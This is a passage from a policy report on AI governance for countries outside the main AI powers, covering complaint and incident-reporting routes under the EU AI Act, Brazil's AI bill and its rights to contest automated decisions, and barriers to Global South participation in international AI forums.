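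One provision that could help researchers outside the EU requires developers, when identifying risks, to consider information from bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The code gives the international network of safety institutes as an example. If the AI Office endorsed the network, developers could be expected to take Kenya's work on Kiswahili into account.

The other provision requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Developers must also publish how they select evaluators and may not retaliate against good-faith testing. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days. The code defines independence by money and control and does not mention where an evaluator is based,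 so a university in Nairobi could apply. However, the developer chooses among the applicants, and the testing has to concern systemic risk.

### Incident reports under the code

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than the four weeks or more that OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property.

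But the code would not have given Australia a right to be told. It names only the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in the EU as recipients of reports. A report has to identify the victim, so European officials could learn that a model had entered another country's health system before that country found out. They would have to follow confidentiality rules when handling the report.

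It is also uncertain whether the code would have covered the breach. The model was internal and apparently did not reach patients' records, so developers could reasonably disagree about whether the breach was "serious". A duty to inform the affected government would be a small addition to the code, since the company would already have written the report.

### Four ways to complain or raise an alarm

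The Act contains four procedures that those outside the EU might hope to use. They differ in who may start them and in what duties the authority then has to that person.

| Procedure | Who may use it | Does location matter? | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | Not according to the article's wording | The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article contains no right to a decision |
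| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | A person whom a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems has seriously affected | Probably | Yes, the organisation that made the decision must explain it |
| Complaint about a model's developer (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on the model | In practice, they probably need to supply the EU | The article contains no duty to reply |
| Alert about a model (Article 90) | Only the EU's scientific panel of independent experts | An alert about a danger must concern a risk "at Union level" | The Commission may act but need not |

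Article 85 is the most open route. It allows complaints to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law. The European Commission's *Recital 170* repeats that "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, and Steptoe, a law firm, notes that complainants need no specific interest in the matter. A Kenyan organisation could therefore probably file a complaint. An authority might object that the Act covers only affected persons in the EU, but Article 85 does not use the term "affected person". The larger obstacle is that the complaint must allege a breach of the Act, and harm outside the EU will often not involve one.

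The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed who handles some of these complaints. The AI Office is now generally the only supervisor where one company develops both the model and the system built on it, as with most developers' own chatbots. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, shows that the office may act on an Article 85 complaint. If a national authority asks it to look into a case, it must reply within four months, saying that it will act or explaining why it will not. Private complainants have no such guarantee. An African regulator with evidence against a chatbot might therefore do better to persuade an EU authority, such as Ireland's, to make the request. If the AI Office then found a breach, it would have to publish its decision and name the company, and regulators elsewhere could use the findings.

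Article 86 gives a narrow group of people the strongest right to an answer. It applies to decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems in fields such as hiring, credit, education and migration, and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The person affected can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

An applicant's location could affect her rights under the Act. Suppose an EU consulate in Lagos refused a Nigerian applicant a visa after an AI system had assessed her application. The Act treats systems that help authorities examine visa applications as high-risk, and the authority making the decision is European. However, the applicant is in Nigeria, and the Act's scope mentions affected persons in the EU. She could argue that Article 86 refers to "any affected person" and that the duty falls on the authority, which the Act clearly covers.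 The courts would have to settle this, and their answer will matter because the people most exposed to European border technology are often outside Europe when it affects them.

A software company in Kampala that finds a fault in a foreign model probably has no right to complain under Article 89 if it sells only in Uganda. The article gives that right to "downstream providers". Under the Act, a "provider" is someone who places a system on the EU market or puts one into service, which the Act defines by reference to use in the EU. A single customer in the EU might be enough for the company to qualify.

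Outsiders cannot issue an alert under Article 90, but they can send evidence to members of the scientific panel, whose alerts may include information the members have gathered themselves. The panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a risk to the EU or meets the criteria for systemic risk. A danger confined to East Africa would therefore not justify an alert on its own.

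### How the 2026 amendments changed the dates

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of any of the four articles, but it postponed many of the duties that a complaint could concern. Rules for high-risk systems in sensitive fields, such as hiring and migration, had been due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

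The duty to document hiring systems therefore does not apply yet, so a complaint today about missing documentation cannot rely on it. The right to an explanation will probably have little practical effect before December 2027 either, because it depends on the high-risk category. The bans on certain uses of AI, in force since February 2025, were not postponed.

The amendments also did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow these rules for new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A complaint about a new frontier model is therefore possible now, but the Commission's enforcement powers are too recent to know how it will treat one.

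### What the health ministry could do

The Act does not cover the ministry's chatbot because the ministry is outside the EU, its contractor does not sell there, and nobody in the EU uses the chatbot's answers. The Act does cover the company that developed the underlying model if that company supplies the model in the EU.

The ministry would still have few grounds for a complaint. It could write to a European authority under Article 85, but giving bad medical advice in one language does not in itself breach the Act. The contractor probably cannot use Article 89, and the nurses and patients have received no decision that would require an explanation under Article 86. The fault is also unlikely to count as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

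The code's provisions on incidents offer a little more. Signatories promise to tell users and other third parties how to report serious incidents. If a woman died after following the chatbot's advice, the ministry could report this to the company. The company would then know that its model might have been involved, and might have to inform the AI Office within 10 days. The deadlines have no geographical limit, but the Act's stated purpose is to prevent harmful effects in the EU, so a company might argue that a death elsewhere did not count. Either way, the provisions do not require the company to reply to the ministry.

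The ministry's best hope might be a European company with the same problem. If a firm in Brussels used the model to advise pregnant migrants in that language, it could ask the developer about the model's known limitations and, if the answer was inadequate, complain under Article 89. If the developer then corrected the model, the correction would probably reach the ministry's chatbot too. The women there would benefit from the Act only because the firm in Brussels had been able to use it.

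### The standards behind the Act

Many of the Act's requirements are too general for an engineer to apply directly. For example, the Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" but sets no numerical threshold. Technical standards fill such gaps. Sengupta describes them as turning abstract principles into specifications that people can implement, audit and enforce.

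Following a standard is optional, but a company that follows a European standard the EU has recognised for this purpose is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Standards can also determine whether a product is checked independently. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products, but the Future of Life Institute shows that manufacturers of high-risk AI products may do so only if they have applied standards or official specifications covering all the requirements. A technical committee's choice of test can therefore matter as much as a parliamentary amendment.

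The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the European standards. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 European countries. None of these countries belongs to the Group of 77, so developing countries have no vote in either organisation.

A country outside Europe can have a vote in the committee on AI run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies may join as participating members, with one vote each, or as observers, who can comment. Taking part can influence European rules indirectly, because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, though they do not always do so. ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI within organisations in 2023, but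 the European bodies began drafting a separate one on quality management to fit the Act. Countries outside Europe have no vote on the text of these separate standards.

China and India are both participating members of the international committee, but membership is a poor measure of how much a country contributes. Experts in working groups write most of the text before countries vote, and attending their meetings regularly takes time, money and specialist staff. Large technology companies can pay employees to do this for years, while a small standards bureau that also sets standards for cement and electrical plugs may not be able to spare anyone.

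Outsiders may also have trouble reading the finished standards, because standards bodies usually sell their documents. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case mainly about toy safety, that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the European standards at issue. The EU law on access to documents gives a right of access only to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in the EU. The institutions may choose to give others access.

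## Brazil's AI bill and the right to contest a decision

Brazil has no vote on the EU AI Act or the European standards behind it, but its Congress can pass its own AI law. Bill 2338/2023 would let people challenge decisions that high-risk AI systems make about them and request human review. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. Two years later, there is no report of a vote in the Chamber of Deputies, so Brazilians cannot yet use the rights in the bill.

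### Where the bill stands in December 2026

On 28 May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he expected the special committee on AI to present its report on 9 June (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). On 9 June he postponed the vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

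The bill remained unsettled after the elections. At a conference on 11 November, the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, still called regulation "the great challenge", according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). He argued that traditional legislation cannot keep pace with the technology, and wanted flexible governance models that can be updated frequently. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who steered the bill through the Senate, told the conference that a vote might still come this year (Correio Braziliense's *Senador Eduardo Gomes defende regulação da IA com controle humanoo* (2026)).

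The Senate's text is therefore the latest version that either house has approved. Deputies will probably change it, and any change would send the bill back to the Senate, so Motta wants a deal in advance. Deputies also have to reconcile the bill with 37 other proposals, which the Chamber had attached to it by 1 October, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). When newly elected deputies take office in February 2027, a bill from the Senate survives the change of legislature but a special committee does not, so the Chamber could lose much of the committee's work if the bill is delayed further.

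### How the Senate wrote it

In 2022, the president of Brazil's Senate appointed a commission of 18 jurists to replace several less detailed AI bills with a single draft. The commission heard more than 70 experts and received 102 written submissions, according to the bill's statement of reasons. It finished in December 2022, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced its draft as a bill the following May.

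Critics objected to the commission's membership. All its members were lawyers, and none was Black or Indigenous, although more than half of Brazilians identify as Black or mixed-race. The commission heard witnesses from outside this group, but its members decided which harms the draft covered. People whom police facial recognition misidentifies, for example, depended on the drafters to take their concerns into account.

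A temporary Senate committee took over the bill on 15 August 2023, according to the report by its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes. He presented a new draft on 24 April 2024. The Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio and the Brazilian consumer group Idec completed their comments on 8 May, only 14 days later. ITS Rio complained in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) that the deadline was too short for a full analysis and asked for much broader participation.

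The committee then extended its deadline five times and incorporated 85 amendments, according to *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), an account by the law firm Covington. The Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, shows that senators were still submitting amendments on the day of the final vote, bringing the total to 240.

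Outsiders can follow much of this process in detail. The Senate publishes each amendment under its sponsor's name, and Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) is a verbatim transcript of the meeting at which the committee approved the bill. The record contains much less about the bargaining that mattered most. Brasil de Fato, a left-leaning news site, reported that government and opposition struck a deal before that meeting and that Gomes withdrew some passages. The committee then approved the bill by a symbolic vote, which does not record senators' individual positions.

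The Chamber's special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, summarised by the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Nobody can tell whether the hearings changed anything until the committee publishes a report.

### What civil society and industry changed

One right in the bill can be traced to civil society. In its comments of May 2024, Idec (2024) asked for a right to protection from unlawful discrimination and to the correction of bias. The text that the Senate approved in December includes this right in almost the same words. Pacheco's original bill had a similar clause, so Idec may have helped to restore the right rather than invent it, and other groups wanted it too. Still, an outsider can find a request followed by a matching clause, which is not the case for the New Delhi declaration.

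Idec also wanted the bill to name a supervisory authority, and the final text names one. This is weaker evidence of Idec's influence because the data protection authority had campaigned publicly for the job.

The change that most clearly favoured industry concerns social media. An earlier version of the bill classed the systems that platforms use to recommend and distribute content as high-risk, but the Senate removed that clause. Brasil de Fato reported that Google, Meta and the National Confederation of Industry were resisting the bill. Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial* reported that Gomes called the removal an agreement between party blocs to get the bill moving. The platforms clearly stood to benefit, but his explanation leaves out who asked for the change, so their influence is an inference.

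Valente and Martins, two researchers close to the campaign for the bill, describe a failed industry attempt to stop regulators from adding new uses of AI to the high-risk list. They also regret the loss of most of the bill's special protections for workers, including measures against mass dismissals and a guarantee of human review. Workers would still have the bill's general rights when an employer uses a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment or promotion.

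### Rights for people affected by AI

The bill sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public bodies, and sets stricter duties for high-risk systems. People's rights also depend on this classification.

| Right | When it applies | What a person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Information | When people interact with an AI system, with narrow exceptions | To know that the system is automated |
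| Non-discrimination | Any AI system | Correction of unlawful or abusive bias |
| Explanation | High-risk systems | The reasons for a decision, recommendation or prediction |
| Contestation | High-risk systems | A review of the result |
| Human review | High-risk systems, depending on context, risk and technical possibilities | A person to re-examine the decision |

Summaries of the bill differ on when the stronger rights apply. DataGuidance (2024) ties explanation and human review to decisions with a relevant legal impact. Earlier drafts covered both those decisions and high-risk systems, so the difference could matter to someone seriously affected by a system not listed as high-risk.

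The duties fall on developers, distributors and organisations that use AI systems. A person contesting a decision would usually start with the organisation that made it. How fast it must answer is less certain. CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, notes that regulators could set special deadlines and simpler procedures for explanations, depending on the size of the organisation. The committee supports lighter duties for small firms, but a person refused by a small firm needs a quick answer just as much.

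A National AI Regulation and Governance System (SIA, in its Portuguese initials) would supervise all this. The columnist Tersandro Vilela explains that the data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the system, while existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors. Under Brazil's constitution, generally only the president can propose laws that give federal agencies new duties, so the government has sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA. According to the business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), the Chamber was expected to consider that bill alongside the Senate's text.

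### A refused benefit

Suppose a woman in Recife applies for a disability benefit that depends on household income. An AI system recommends refusal because it counted the wages of a brother who moved out last year, and the benefits agency follows the recommendation.

Current law gives her limited means to contest the refusal. Brazil's data protection law already lets her request a review of a decision based solely on automated processing. But in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement that a person carry out the review, so a second automated check might be enough. If an official had clicked "confirm" on the refusal, the agency could also argue that the decision was not solely automated. She could appeal through the ordinary benefits procedure or go to court, but she might not know that software had counted her brother's wages.

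Under the bill, systems that assess eligibility for social assistance are high-risk. If such a system counted the wages of a brother who had moved out against an applicant, she could ask the agency for a free explanation in plain language, which should show her that the wages were counted. She could then contest the result with proof of her brother's new address and ask for a person to review the case. The agency would have to answer, even if a contractor had built the system on a foreign model. If the agency did not answer, she could complain to the supervisory authority, probably the ANPD in this case, or sue.

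Human review would help her only if the reviewer had the time to read her documents and the power to change the outcome. An agency could satisfy the wording by giving one employee several hundred cases a day, so the value of the right depends on the agency's staffing.

It is less clear whether a refused loan would count as a high-risk decision. Idec complained in May 2024 that Gomes's draft did not class credit scoring as high-risk, although the original bill had. The approved list includes systems that decide access to essential private services, but a bank could argue that a personal loan is not one. Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) nevertheless gives loan approval as an example of a use that would face stricter rules. A court or regulator will have to decide the question if the Chamber does not.

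The Brazilian bill puts the rights to an explanation, a challenge and human review in one law, whereas Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides only an explanation. Under both, the person's claim is mainly against the organisation that made the decision. So the woman in Recife could get her benefit without anyone correcting the model, and if the health ministry with the faulty chatbot were in Brazil, it would itself have to answer to patients.

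### Could Brazil see a foreign developer's safety tests?

The bill has separate rules for the model itself. Developers of general-purpose and generative AI would have to assess the expected level of risk, including any systemic risk, which the bill defines by the effect on fundamental rights. Before a developer could sell a system that posed systemic risk in Brazil, it would have to document its tests and the risks it could not remove. It would also have to publish a summary of the system's training data.

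The ANPD could therefore probably demand a foreign developer's test records once the model was on sale in Brazil. This would be a gain over the Seoul commitments, under which a company shares unpublished details only with its home government and others it trusts. But the bill leaves much to later regulation, including when the duties can be simplified or waived. Companies would also claim trade secrecy. Test records are less useful than access to the model, because the developer chooses what to test and in which languages.

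The fines may be too small to make a reluctant company comply. *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*, a summary by the data protection firm Brownpipe, puts them at up to R$50 million (about $9 million) or 2% of the corporate group's revenue. This clause appears to be modelled on the data protection law, which caps fines at R$50 million. A leading AI company could pay that without much trouble.

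Brazil's market gives the ANPD more influence than the fines do. Diniz and Redondo (2026), in *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO*, cite OpenAI figures that place Brazil third in the world in ChatGPT use, behind the United States and India. Brazilians send it about 215 million messages a day. Brazilian authorities have also shown they will restrict large foreign companies. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, then lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to changes. The same year the Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than five weeks, until the company paid its fines and appointed a legal representative.

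On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets, according to Veja's *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs*. If the Senate also approves it, large technology companies would have to keep an office and a representative in Brazil, which would give regulators a local contact for their questions.

Still, none of this would let Brazil see a model before its release elsewhere. A company could also withhold a product from Brazil, as Meta did in Europe. A company is most likely to grant a request for test records if it has already prepared them for California or the European Commission, since sending another copy takes little effort.

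### Guidance in India and the African Union

India has chosen not to write a general AI law for now. In November 2025, its IT ministry published AI Governance Guidelines that set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint". The guidelines rely on existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and information technology, and recommend voluntary commitments, a database of AI incidents and ways for users to complain to companies. New government bodies, including the planned safety institute, are to advise on risks.

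An Indian applicant in the same position as the woman in Recife could use the courts or the ordinary appeal procedure, but the guidelines would give her no new claim. Their advantage is that a ministry can revise them in months, while Brazil has spent more than four years on a law not yet in force. India can still legislate if voluntary measures fail, though by then agencies and companies may have built their systems without any way to explain a decision.

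The African Union's position is different because it cannot easily legislate for its 55 members. Its Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, encourages governments to adopt national strategies, review their laws, invest in skills and data, and cooperate on safety. It gives a person in Malawi no right to invoke against an agency. Binding continental rules would take much longer. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. The strategy may still help a small ministry that needs a starting point for its own law.

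### An imported model?

Covington describes Brazil's bill as modelled on the EU AI Act, and its risk categories support this. In *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority*, Subramanian, Dash and Yadav (2026) summarise discussions in which speakers warned that risk-based rules often assume mature institutions and stable regulatory capacity. The speakers wanted rules to adapt to local conditions, and worried that a focus on technical risk assessment would sideline human rights.

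Brazil departed from the European proposal on rights, however. The jurists' draft of December 2022 contained rights to explanation, contestation and human participation, while the European Commission's proposal at the time had no right to an explanation. The drafters could build on Brazil's own data protection and consumer law. The bill combines risk categories with individual rights, roughly as the speakers recommended.

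Brazilian writers disagree more about how much to learn from abroad than about whether to do so. Albino (2026), in *Regular a IA é disputar quem organiza o nosso futuro*, argues that Brazil can engage with foreign regulatory models without copying them. Hungria, in a dissertation at the University of Brasília, finds that engagement with international frameworks strengthens the bill's technical basis. Rules similar to those abroad would also spare companies from preparing different documents for each country. The danger is that Brazil borrows duties that only a regulator of European size could carry out, such as checking a frontier model's safety tests.

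### Can Brazil enforce these rights?

Supporters of the bill point out that AI already affects millions of people who have no reliable way to get an answer. Guidance helps them only when the organisation chooses to follow it. A binding right would also require agencies to explain their systems, which gives them a reason to buy ones they can explain. The lack of a law harms companies too. At a congressional debate in August, Marcos Alves de Souza of the culture ministry said that the lack of a law increased legal uncertainty and encouraged copyright lawsuits, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Even FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, which wants rules that leave room for innovation, says that having no specific framework creates uncertainty.

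Opponents can accept all this and still doubt that the state could carry out the bill. The ANPD already enforces the data protection law and recently began supervising social networks, where it has fined TikTok for failing to protect minors. Coordinating AI supervision across the economy would add work that needs scarce specialists. Jornal Empresas & Negócios argues that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less so, and companies that face several regulators with unfinished rules would have reason to agree. If an unenforced right persuades people that someone is checking, it may also leave them worse off than honest guidance would.

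A rival bill, 762/2026, is narrower and concentrates on sectors where an error can cause people to lose their lives, rights or essential services, according to Diniz and Redondo. The Chamber is considering consumer rights related to AI separately. In June its science committee approved a bill that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Deputies could pass some of these rights without settling every dispute over the general law.

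The objection about capacity is convincing for frontier models, since few governments can judge a developer's safety tests, but less so for the case of the woman in Recife. The agency handling her claim already employs people who decide benefit claims, and Brazil has public defenders who can contest a refusal and courts that can review it. Most of the cost of explaining and reviewing a decision would fall on the organisation that chose to automate it, so those rights could take effect before the ANPD is able to evaluate a frontier model.

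## What stands in the way, and the proposed remedies

Brazil's Congress can pass an AI law on its own, but a government or campaign group that wants to influence rules written elsewhere first has to get to the meetings, follow the discussion and understand the evidence. Even then, a company may refuse to share what it knows, or a powerful government may refuse to negotiate. Several bodies have proposed remedies since 2025, but by December 2026 the most ambitious were still proposals.

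### Travel, visas and language

Zambia abstained in November 2026 when a UN committee voted on a draft resolution about the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia cited the lack of secured resources for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly had left travel support to voluntary donations.

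People outside government also depend on donations. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) in Delhi brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to the New Delhi summit. That was a large group for two non-profits to host, but the summit drew hundreds of thousands of people.

Paying for travel does not help people who cannot get a visa. In 2024 the Schengen countries, which include Switzerland, refused about 15% of short-stay visa applications worldwide but around 46% of those made in Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal, according to European Commission statistics. These figures include tourists, and people with a conference invitation may be refused less often. New York could be harder to reach than Geneva. A US proclamation that took effect on 1 January 2026 suspended ordinary visitor visas for nationals of more than 30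 countries, including Malawi, Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia. It exempts diplomats and some people travelling on UN business, so independent researchers and campaigners are the most likely to miss the second Dialogue.

Campaigners want organisers to pay for travel and help with visas. This would remove a barrier to participation, but organisers cannot make a consulate grant a visa. Hickok and colleagues add that paying for travel is not enough, because many who attend speak on panels but have no part in setting the agenda. Online sessions are cheaper and need no visa, but remote participants miss the private conversations in which delegates often settle the wording.

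Language can also exclude officials who attend meetings. The UN interprets its formal meetings into six official languages, but diplomats usually negotiate texts in informal consultations, in English and without interpreters. A Mozambican official who works in Portuguese gets no interpretation into that language in either setting. Automatic interpretation would be cheap, but it works worst for many of the people who need it. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors in under 6% of cases in English and over 60% in Yoruba, according to Gates Foundation figures in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). Hiring more human interpreters would add costs when the UN says its 2026 budget cut spending by about 15% and staffing by nearly 19%.

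### Small delegations and many forums

The UN's scientific panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Between May and September 2027, a foreign ministry that wants to keep up will have to prepare for the second Dialogue, the Geneva summit and the start of the Assembly session that reviews the Global Digital Compact. In some ministries, one official covers all of this along with telecoms and cybercrime. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, warned at the first Dialogue that AI had reached institutions already strained by earlier digital issues (APC, 2026).

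A small delegation that skips a meeting loses its chance to influence the text. It may also lose track of the process, even when all the drafts and submissions are online, because it needs someone to read them.

One proposed remedy, from the first Dialogue, is a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. As Chatham House describes it, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, so that a ministry could reuse its work from one forum in another. Chatham House also recommends holding the UN meeting alongside existing technology conferences in Geneva to save money.

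None of this would be binding, which makes it easier to agree on. But Chatham House warns that poor handling could fragment governance further, and that sharing a venue with industry events would require safeguards against corporate influence. A new coordinating hub would also give already overworked officials another body to follow.

### Staff who can read a model evaluation

There seems to be no international count of officials who can interpret or repeat a test of a frontier model. The nearest figure is for national AI strategies. In 2024, 59% of UN member states had no strategy, including 84% of the least developed countries, according to the Secretary-General's report, United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). This is a rough proxy, because a country with a strategy can lack testers, and a country can have a good university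 laboratory without having a strategy. Still, a government without a strategy is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge a developer's cyber tests.

The shortage of expertise blocks both visibility and contestability. Officials who cannot interpret a published result gain little from its publication and will struggle to gather evidence for a complaint. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, add that governments without their own experts cannot negotiate confidently with developers. These governments may leave their lawmaking to foreign consultants or companies.

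One remedy already under way is the AI for Good Lab, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, announced in July 2026. The lab is meant to train officials, advise on policy and give countries access to data, computing and models in test environments. It builds on pilots in ten countries, including Cameroon, Mozambique, Nepal, Peru and Zambia, according to WAM's *ITU launches 'AI for Good Lab' to help developing economies* (2026). Its purpose is to help countries deploy AI. It could help the health ministry check its faulty chatbot's answers, but it probably would not teach anyone to judge whether a developer's bioweapons test was sound.

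In November the UN's scientific panel published a brief on AI capacity, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. The panel found that countries can build AI capacity without developing frontier models, and that test sets written with native speakers let them check how systems perform in their own languages. For example, a few engineers working with nurses could test a health chatbot this way.

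Keeping those engineers is difficult because technology companies can pay them far more than a ministry can. A white paper launched at the Emirates' mission to the UN in September proposes, among other things, that philanthropists fund independent evaluation. It estimates that less than 1% of AI investment goes to social impact. Microsoft and the Emirati developer G42 took part in the launch, so evaluators funded by such a group would need a firm right to publish unwelcome results.

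### Computing power in two countries

*Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* reports that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and that António Guterres raised this concentration at the first Dialogue. All other countries, including Japan and all of Europe, share the rest. UN Trade and Development estimates that around 100 firms control most AI research, patents and computing power (WAM's *Global AI market to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033*, 2026).

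This concentration is less of an obstacle to visibility than it looks. Testing a model over the internet takes little computing power, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and examine the many Chinese models whose weights are public. Concentration matters more for contestability. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) that because frontier development is almost entirely in the United States and China, nothing forces those two countries to consult the rest.

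The usual proposed remedy is for countries to pool computing resources. Chatham House suggests "compute coalitions" in which countries share hardware and expertise, and cites Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. UN Trade and Development proposes a global shared facility. Both proposals would help researchers, but many of the chips would come from American suppliers under American export rules. More processors would also not give a university in Accra more say over what a Californian company releases.

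### What developers keep secret

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks, and none of them promises outside evaluators the freedom to report independently. When developers share unpublished details at all, they tend to share them with their home governments.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Detailed records of dangerous tests could help attackers, and sharing them with all 193 UN members would mean sending them to North Korea. Even friendly governments have leaks. Developers also have a fair claim to protect designs that rivals could copy.

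Concerns about misuse and trade secrets justify only some of what companies withhold. A developer could, without helping anyone build a weapon, say which languages it tested, who ran the tests and whether the model passed. Publishing a model's error rate on medical questions in Kiswahili might embarrass the company, but it seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

UN Trade and Development proposes a public disclosure system for AI, similar to companies' environmental and social reporting. This would make AI companies more transparent if they all had to answer the same questions. But companies have often used their environmental and social reports to present their best figures. To prevent this, a government would have to make disclosure compulsory and check it, and the governments best placed to do so are again those of the developers' home countries.

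### Summits without a secretariat

After four meetings, the AI summit series still has no secretariat, no formal monitoring of promises and no rule for choosing hosts. Hickok and colleagues note that Switzerland's role as host in 2027 was confirmed only in New Delhi, 16 months before the event. In April, they wrote that the United Arab Emirates had announced it would co-host in 2027 as well as host in 2028, but that this was unconfirmed. A group in Lusaka, for example, cannot plan around such announcements if it needs a year to raise travel money.

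Because there is no institution, someone who believes a company has ignored its New Delhi commitments also has no office to complain to, and each year's host has no duty to ask about the previous year's promises.

A permanent secretariat could keep a register of commitments and follow up with the companies and governments that made them. But it would also need members, a budget and a governing board, and the countries that paid for it would expect to control it. India could put access first partly because nobody could tell a host what to discuss. The G20's system is a cheaper compromise. Like the AI summits, the G20 has no permanent secretariat, but its presidency rotates among groups of countries, and the previous, current and next hosts work together. If the AI summits adopted a similar rule, Southern governments would at least know when their turn to host was coming.

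### Why the United States refuses

White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States, the world's leading AI power, has thus ruled out the kind of process in which most Southern governments could participate. Its officials have given several reasons.

The first obstacle concerns control. When the UN appointed its scientific panel in February, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She said such governments wanted to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. She also said her government intended to speed up innovation, and she criticised the panel's selection as opaque.

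Kratsios also told other governments that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology for their people's benefit, and that technological self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country. He said American companies would build the infrastructure and the partner country would own it.

Some of these arguments have merit. Authoritarian governments do use UN votes to promote their own views, and outsiders cannot easily tell why the UN chose these panel members over the other candidates. A country that refused American models on principle might also deprive its citizens of useful tools. But the panel and the Dialogue have no authority over AI that anyone could abuse, and owning an American-built data centre does not give a country the right to see how the developer tested the model running on it. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested that some major powers had another motive,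 which was to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly (CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026).

Other countries can respond by outvoting the United States. The draft resolution on which Zambia abstained passed in committee by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian news reports give 42. Russia introduced the text, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. It also calls for wider access for developing countries and for preventing a few states and companies from monopolising AI. The Assembly was due to make the final decision in December.

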